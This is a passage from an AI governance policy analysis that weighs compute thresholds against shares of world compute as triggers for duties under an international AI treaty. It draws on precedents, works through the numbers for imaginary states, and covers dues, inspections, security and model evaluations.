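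The few known cases are weak evidence that developers limit training runs to stay under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Qwen-2.5 72B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in September 2024, a month after the AI Act entered into force, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, but a developer who only wanted to avoid the threshold would have no reason to stop at half of it or less. Chinese developers' limited access to chips and many companies' preference for models that are cheap to run could also explain the smaller training runs. Strong bunching below the threshold would leave a gap just above it, but nine of the 25 models with a figure on Epoch AI's list are estimated at between 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

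Small shifts of training runs to just below the line would be hard to detect, partly because few runs fall there. Under the assumptions used earlier to count runs above a line, where the year's training compute is seven times the largest run, only about 1.6 runs a year would fall between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP without duties. If duties cost $10 million and developers behaved as in the simple model above, about eight more runs a year would move down to the line. With exact figures for every run, that increase would be obvious, but an increase of one or two runs a year would look like chance for a long time.

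Outsiders don't have exact figures for training compute, and Garicano and colleagues show that errors in measured firm size can hide bunching. When they raised the error in their model from 0.15 to 0.5 on a logarithmic scale, the effect of the French rules became almost invisible. Epoch AI's best grade of training-compute estimate has an interval of a factor of three in each direction, which corresponds to an error of about 0.67. If a run took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, an estimate of that quality would have only about a one in eight chance of falling between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25.

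Round numbers also make clusters at thresholds harder to interpret. Self-employed Pakistanis often reported incomes in round thousands, which created clusters unrelated to tax, so Waseem had to compare the notches with similar round numbers where the tax rate didn't change. FLOP figures can be round too, like the 10^25 given for both Inflection-2 and Inflection-2.5. Such a figure doesn't show which side of the threshold a model is on, let alone whether anyone chose that side deliberately.

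Outsiders know of fewer models above 10^26 operations than Epoch AI projected. Such a shortfall is one of the two signs of bunching, but secrecy and the turn to reasoning models explain it at least as well. Firms also probably had little reason to stay below the line. The US executive order required only reports and lasted 15 months, and California's law, which uses the same line, took effect only in January 2026.

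The EU line has had little time to change behaviour either. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine general-purpose AI providers a year later. Rebuttal and designation also give firms less reason to stay just below the line than a treaty would, since being below it doesn't guarantee an exemption. A lack of bunching under the EU's rules would therefore be weak evidence about a treaty with a hard line and heavier duties. Such a treaty would create an incentive to stay below its line from the first day, so the treaty body would need accurate reports from before then to measure the response.

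### How far the precedents carry over

The treaty limited a warship's weight, which was hard to check even though the ship itself was hard to hide. Foreign officers could count a cruiser's guns and estimate its length from a photograph, and building one took years in a known shipyard. But when the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* docked at Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, the British staff there found that it was well over the 10,000-ton limit. Several Japanese cruisers were also too heavy. If navies could understate the weight of a ship in plain view, a state could understate a compute figure that exists only in a company's records.

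Gases leave evidence in the air that nobody can remove. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although reported production was close to zero. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan later traced around half of the increase to eastern China. A finished training run leaves no such trace, so the precedents probably understate how much misreporting a FLOP threshold would attract if the treaty had no inspectors.

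Installed chips are easier to observe than training runs because they need buildings and a lot of power. But measuring by share also gives every state a reason to under-report, however far it is from a threshold. If a $100 million budget were divided by declared share, a state with 10% of the world's compute would save about $0.9 million by leaving out a tenth of its chips, and a state with 70% would save about $2.3 million.

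These savings are small. The first state, with two million H100-equivalents, would save about $4.50 per hidden chip, the price of renting an H100 for two and a half hours. A government would hardly risk being caught for that, just as governments don't falsify their national accounts to save on UN dues. If the duties were inspections of military data centres or limits on growth, states would gain far more by hiding chips. A threshold would then tempt only the states near it to hide them, while a share would tempt every state to some degree, and those with the most chips the most.

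## Rules that combine a threshold and a share

A treaty could base some duties on a state's number of frontier training runs and others on its share of world compute, or it could impose duties on any state that meets either test.

### Proposals with more than one trigger

Several proposals already combine two measures of compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), the "pause button" proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, uses training FLOP as its main trigger and FLOP/s to judge what a cluster could train. Two of the drafts that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's, set legal limits on both the size of a training run and the speed of a cluster.

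In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes different duties for frontier runs and data centres. At first, companies would have to notify their government before a frontier run. Later, they would also have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually perhaps wait for approval. Large data centres would report how their chips are used, and auditors would check the reports. An international agency modelled on the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, would monitor the national rules.

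Other authors want to combine compute with different kinds of measures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* finds any single metric inadequate. It sorts the candidates into four groups: properties of the developer (such as number of employees), the resources used to make the model (such as training compute), properties of the model itself (such as test results) and the model's impact (such as number of users). LawAI, a legal research institute, also supports combining compute thresholds with other metrics. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an October 2026 opinion column in The Indian Express, proposes several layers of rules, with international monitoring of compute only for the most capable systems.

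None of these proposals bases a state's duties on its share of the world's compute. The five rules below are therefore illustrations, not published plans, and most of their numbers are invented.

### Five rules

Under the first four rules, a state either has the heavier duties or doesn't. The fifth divides the duties into two groups.

1. A state has the duties if it has at least one run above 10^26 FLOP.
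2. A state has the duties if it holds at least 1% of the world's AI compute.
3. A state has the duties if it has at least one run within a factor of ten of the largest run to date.
4. A state has the duties if it meets the test in rule 2 or the test in rule 3.
5. Every member pays $1 million a year for each percentage point of world compute it holds, but no less than $0.2 million and no more than $50 million. Separately, each run that meets the test in rule 3 brings duties of notification, security and evaluation, which apply only to that run.

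The test in rule 3 comes from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), which also describes how a regulator could apply it. At the start of each three-month period, the regulator would look up the largest existing model. Any model trained in that period would be covered if it was at least a tenth as large. Developers would then know the threshold for the next three months. A five-month training run could start under one threshold and finish under another, so a treaty would have to say which date determines whether the model is covered.

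### The five states now and in four years

The table applies the rules to the imaginary states A to E from the section on arithmetic. These states hold 70%, 10%, 5%, 0.1% and 0.1% of the world's compute. Every state's chip stock grows 2.5-fold a year, so the shares stay constant, and every state's largest run grows fourfold a year. Where a cell has two answers, the first is for today and the second is for four years later.

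| State | Largest run now (FLOP) | Largest run in four years (FLOP) | Rule 1: above 10^26 | Rule 2: 1% share | Rule 3: near the largest run | Rule 4: rule 2 or 3 | Rule 5: dues and run duties, at both dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^29 | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes | $50 million, plus run duties |
| B | 2 × 10^26 | 5.1 × 10^28 | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes | $10 million, plus run duties |
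| C | None | None | No / No | Yes / Yes | No / No | Yes / Yes | $5 million |
| D | 1.2 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^27 | No / Yes | No / No | No / No | No / No | $0.2 million |
| E | 0.9 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^27 | No / Yes | No / No | No / No | No / No | $0.2 million |

Only rule 1 gives different answers at the two dates. D passes 10^26 FLOP after about 18 months and E after about 21, although their shares of world compute haven't changed and they are as far behind A as before. Even if their largest runs grew only as fast as their chip stocks, they would still pass the line within three years. Belfield notes that governments intend the 10^26 line to rise over time so that it affects only a few systems. If runs keep growing fourfold a year, the line would have to rise just as fast to keep D and E out, reaching 2.6 × 10^28 FLOP by the end of the period.

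C has duties only under the rules that use share. It has a million chips today and would have 39 million in four years, but it would still have no runs to declare.

If chip counts grew 3.3-fold a year, the rate Emberson gives for total capacity since 2022 in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, C would have nearly 120 million chips after four years. Every answer in the table would still be the same, because all five states are assumed to grow at the same rate. In practice, shares change, and a state that bought chips faster than the others could cross 1%.

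The width of the band in rule 3 also makes fairly little difference for these five states. Kumar and Manning consider bands of 0.5 and 1.5 orders of magnitude, or factors of about 3 and 32. Both would cover A and B and leave out D and E. The width matters more for the treaty body's workload, because Kumar and Manning's median forecast is six to eight new models a year in the narrow band and 20 to 24 in the wide one.

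Rule 4 gives the same answers as rule 2 here, but the run test still matters, at least at first. A state with 0.5% of today's compute has 100,000 chips, which at 40% utilisation could reach rule 3's present line of 5 × 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks. A pure share rule would miss that state. The California report makes a similar point about companies, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small organisation with an influential model.

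The run test would add less each year, because the largest runs grow faster than the world's stock of chips. Today a state could reach the relative line in 90 days with 0.08% of the world's compute, if it used every chip. After four years it would need about 0.5%, and after about five and a half it would need 1%, when rule 2 would already cover it. These figures assume 16-bit training at 40% utilisation. With 8-bit training, a state would need half the share.

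### Ways to soften a cliff

The California report notes that most risks vary continuously, while thresholds divide things into separate groups. At least four methods could make the division less abrupt, but each would add delay, complexity or bargaining.

Graduated duties increase with a state's share instead of taking full effect at a single threshold. If duties started at a share of 0.5% and rose steadily to their full weight at 1.5%, a state at 0.99% would have 49% of them and a state at 1.01% would have 51%. The treaty body would then have to measure every state in that range fairly precisely, and the members would have to agree on two numbers instead of one. Some duties, such as reporting a training run, also can't be divided the way dues can.

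Steps are easier to write into a treaty than a slope, but the rules change abruptly at each step. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a draft by Bilge in which only a joint international laboratory may train models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody may train above 2.5 × 10^25. Pakistani taxpayers bunched below several notches in the same tax schedule, and developers could similarly keep their training runs just below each of Bilge's thresholds.

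Averaging over several years keeps a single unusual year from changing a state's duties. The United Nations does this with national income when it sets its members' dues. The drawback is delay, which is worst for the fastest-growing states. If a state's share goes from 0.4% to 0.8% to 1.6% in three successive years, its three-year average is 0.93%, so it would still be below a 1% line even though its current share is 1.6%.

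Averaging makes little sense for training runs. A state that trained nothing for two years and then completed a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would have a three-year average of 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, but the model would be just as capable as if the state had trained one like it every year.

A third device sets a lower line for leaving a tier than for entering it. A state might take on duties at 1% and lose them only below 0.7%. Without the gap, a state that moved between 0.95% and 1.05% would keep changing tiers, and so might a state whose estimated share changed while its actual share did not. While the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, a state that stopped buying chips would fall from 1% to 0.7% in under five months, so the delay in leaving would be short.

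This approach treats two states with the same share differently. A state at 0.85% would have duties if its share had once been above 1%, but not if it had never reached 1%, and a state that had duties for this reason would surely complain. Going above 1% also becomes harder to undo, so a state just below 1% has a stronger reason to stay below it.

As the largest training run grows, a relative threshold stops covering models that are no less dangerous than before. A separate exit line for training runs would address this weakness. Under rule 3, B's run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would drop out after a year, once the largest run had grown fourfold. If duties ended only when a run was one-thirtieth the size of the largest, they would last about nine and a half months longer.

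Finally, the treaty could make the line a rebuttable presumption, as the EU does for models. A state above it would have the duties unless it persuaded the treaty body that it shouldn't. C could argue that its chips only serve customers and ask for lighter inspections. This is the most accurate of the four devices and probably the slowest. It also favours states with good lawyers and powerful allies.

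The presumption would need to keep the duties in force while the treaty body decides, and the state shouldn't decide its own case. The California report mentions an AI law in New York that let the regulated organisations decide for themselves whether it applied to them. Widespread "null compliance" followed, meaning that few organisations did anything and outsiders couldn't tell whether they should have.

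### Could C prove what its chips do?

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a kind of evidence that C could use. AI companies would log every job on their chips, convert the chip-hours to a common unit such as H100-equivalents, and sort the jobs by purpose. They would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. In one example, a company uses 64% of its compute for research that makes models more capable and 19% to serve customers. Another 7% is idle, and the rest goes to safeguards and other work.

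The proposal is for companies that want to show they have slowed down, but a host state could ask for the same logs from every operator in its territory. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method isn't robust enough if companies have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that auditors could limit the error to about 6% with further measures.

For C, even 6% would be 60,000 chips, which at 40% utilisation could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about seven weeks. An audit of that quality could show that C mostly serves customers, and so justify lighter duties, but it couldn't rule out a hidden frontier run. C would therefore still need some inspections.

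### Which duties suit which measure

The California report advises policymakers to match a threshold to its purpose and to consider when the quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can verify it. The report discusses companies' models and doesn't apply this advice to states, but doing so suggests dividing the duties much as rule 5 does.

A share is a good basis for dues. Members can divide dues as finely as they like, nobody needs the money on a particular day, and last year's figures are good enough. An error of one percentage point costs a state $1 million under rule 5, which is inconvenient but not dangerous. The share only determines how members divide the budget, so they would still have to agree on the budget's size. If they kept the rates in rule 5 for four years, inspectors would have the same money to watch 39 times as much compute.

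Inspection budgets can also follow compute share, because the work depends mainly on the number of chips and buildings. If budgets followed the count of frontier runs instead, C would get no inspectors, although its million chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about three days. Belfield describes one inexpensive check, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an unreported run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is running.

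A state's share of world compute is a poor trigger for duties that have to begin before a model exists. Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, but statisticians might not work out the state's share until months later, and that share doesn't measure any particular run.

Security duties should also attach to the training run, because they protect a specific set of weights that a thief needs to copy only once. RAND defines five levels of security, and Belfield reports that by 2024 no company had reached the third, at which it could probably stop organised criminals. A treaty could require that level for every run near the frontier. Raising a state's security duties in proportion to its chips would do little good if the weights held by its one frontier developer remained easy to steal.

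Evaluations also apply to individual models, and a relative threshold would keep the number of evaluations manageable. If each one cost $1 million, an invented figure, the total would be about $15 million a year under Kumar and Manning's median forecast and about $35 million at the top of their 90% interval. Rule 5 would raise about $80 million from the whole imaginary world, enough to cover even the higher amount.

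The results of those evaluations could themselves trigger duties. If an evaluation found that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the security duties for that model should continue however far the frontier moved. The California report likewise suggests classifying by test results where the aim is to prevent misuse of a particular capability. Using test results this way would fix the worst fault of a relative line, but the tests are still unreliable.

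Every member would have to declare its large clusters, even if it had a tiny share and no frontier runs, because otherwise nobody could calculate the shares or notice a new run. Rule 5 similarly requires every member to pay a small amount, at least $0.2 million.

Some duties may fit companies better than states or models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests regulating the large businesses that develop frontier AI, partly because a system's capabilities also depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. Under a treaty, a state with a frontier run could meet its security duty by regulating the whole company that trained the model, which would also protect the company's smaller models.

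### A single line is easier to agree on

Governments can understand "report every run above 10^26 FLOP" without an annex. Rule 5 requires a chip count for each member, an estimate of the world total and the size of the largest run, and states could argue about all three. Heim and Koessler list ease of measurement among the main advantages of training compute.

Verifying compliance with a threshold alone is already difficult. According to Ansari, international proposals depend on tools that aren't ready for regulators, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. Adding a share would require better chip statistics than exist now. For example, China's and Malaysia's customs records don't match on the servers traded between them.

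Using the share only for dues would remove much of this difficulty, since mistakes would then affect only how much a state pays. A fixed threshold also doesn't stay simple for long. LawAI considers it inevitable that any threshold will become obsolete and wants quick, regular updates built in from the start. The Carnegie Endowment warns that giving a regulator the power to update its criteria may not be enough, because updating is itself hard. It would be even harder among states that stand to gain or lose from the change.

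For a treaty's first year or two, though, the objection is probably right. D and E wouldn't reach 10^26 FLOP for 18 months or more, and a treaty that began with plain notification above that line could add the relative line and the dues later. Scher and colleagues plan something similar for their own draft, in which the treaty's technical body uses reports on monitored runs to follow how AI is developing and to help it adjust the thresholds. The second stage might never come, so the treaty would need to fix the date and the formula at signing.

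### Two states would have most of the duties

According to Epoch AI's customs estimates, the United States and China have about 82% of the AI compute supplied since 2022. Duties proportional to compute share would therefore fall mostly on these two governments, and neither has shown much interest in accepting them. According to The Indian Express, neither signed a call by 20 countries and the European Union to keep AI under human control, possibly with a global oversight body. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, rejected centralised international control of AI at the UN Security Council.

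Counting frontier runs wouldn't relieve A and B of duties. Under rule 3, they are the only states with any, while a share also brings in C and collects something from every other state. The sums are also small, since the ceiling of $50 million is less than the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimate it costs to rent the chips for one run of 10^26 FLOP.

A government that objected would more likely be worried about inspectors in its data centres or about paying for an organisation that other states control. It might ask for votes in proportion to its dues, which would leave smaller states with little say. China would also complain that its dues depended heavily on which estimate of its compute share the treaty body used.

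As at the United Nations, the other members would have to cover the amount the ceiling takes off the richest member's dues. If dues still had to total $100 million, B's would rise from $10 million to nearly $17 million and C's from $5 million to about $8 million. Both could reasonably object to that discount.

### Host states may refuse

C trains no models, and most of the profit from its data centres probably goes to foreign companies. Its government could argue that the duties belong to the companies' home states. It could also stay out of the treaty and advertise this to anyone looking for a place to put chips.

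The dues alone wouldn't justify that. C would owe $5 million, or $5 a year for each chip, which is less than three hours' rent at $1.80 an hour. The government could collect it from the operators. Inspections are a more serious problem, because C would have to open buildings that belong to another country's companies and might hold another country's secrets.

Assigning the chips to their users would satisfy C but would create a loophole in rule 5. If all of C's customers were in A, which already pays the maximum, A's bill wouldn't change, while C's would fall to the $0.2 million floor. The treaty would lose $4.8 million a year, and any company from A could place chips abroad without adding to anyone's dues. A fee per chip, paid by the operator and collected by the host, would avoid this. The host would also have to admit the inspectors, since nobody else can.

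Belfield's plan gives host states a stronger reason to accept. Only countries whose rules the international agency had certified could import state-of-the-art chips, so C couldn't refuse the duties and keep its business growing. But C could still run its existing million chips for years. The plan would also require the few countries that make and export the chips, above all the United States, to apply the same condition to friends and rivals.
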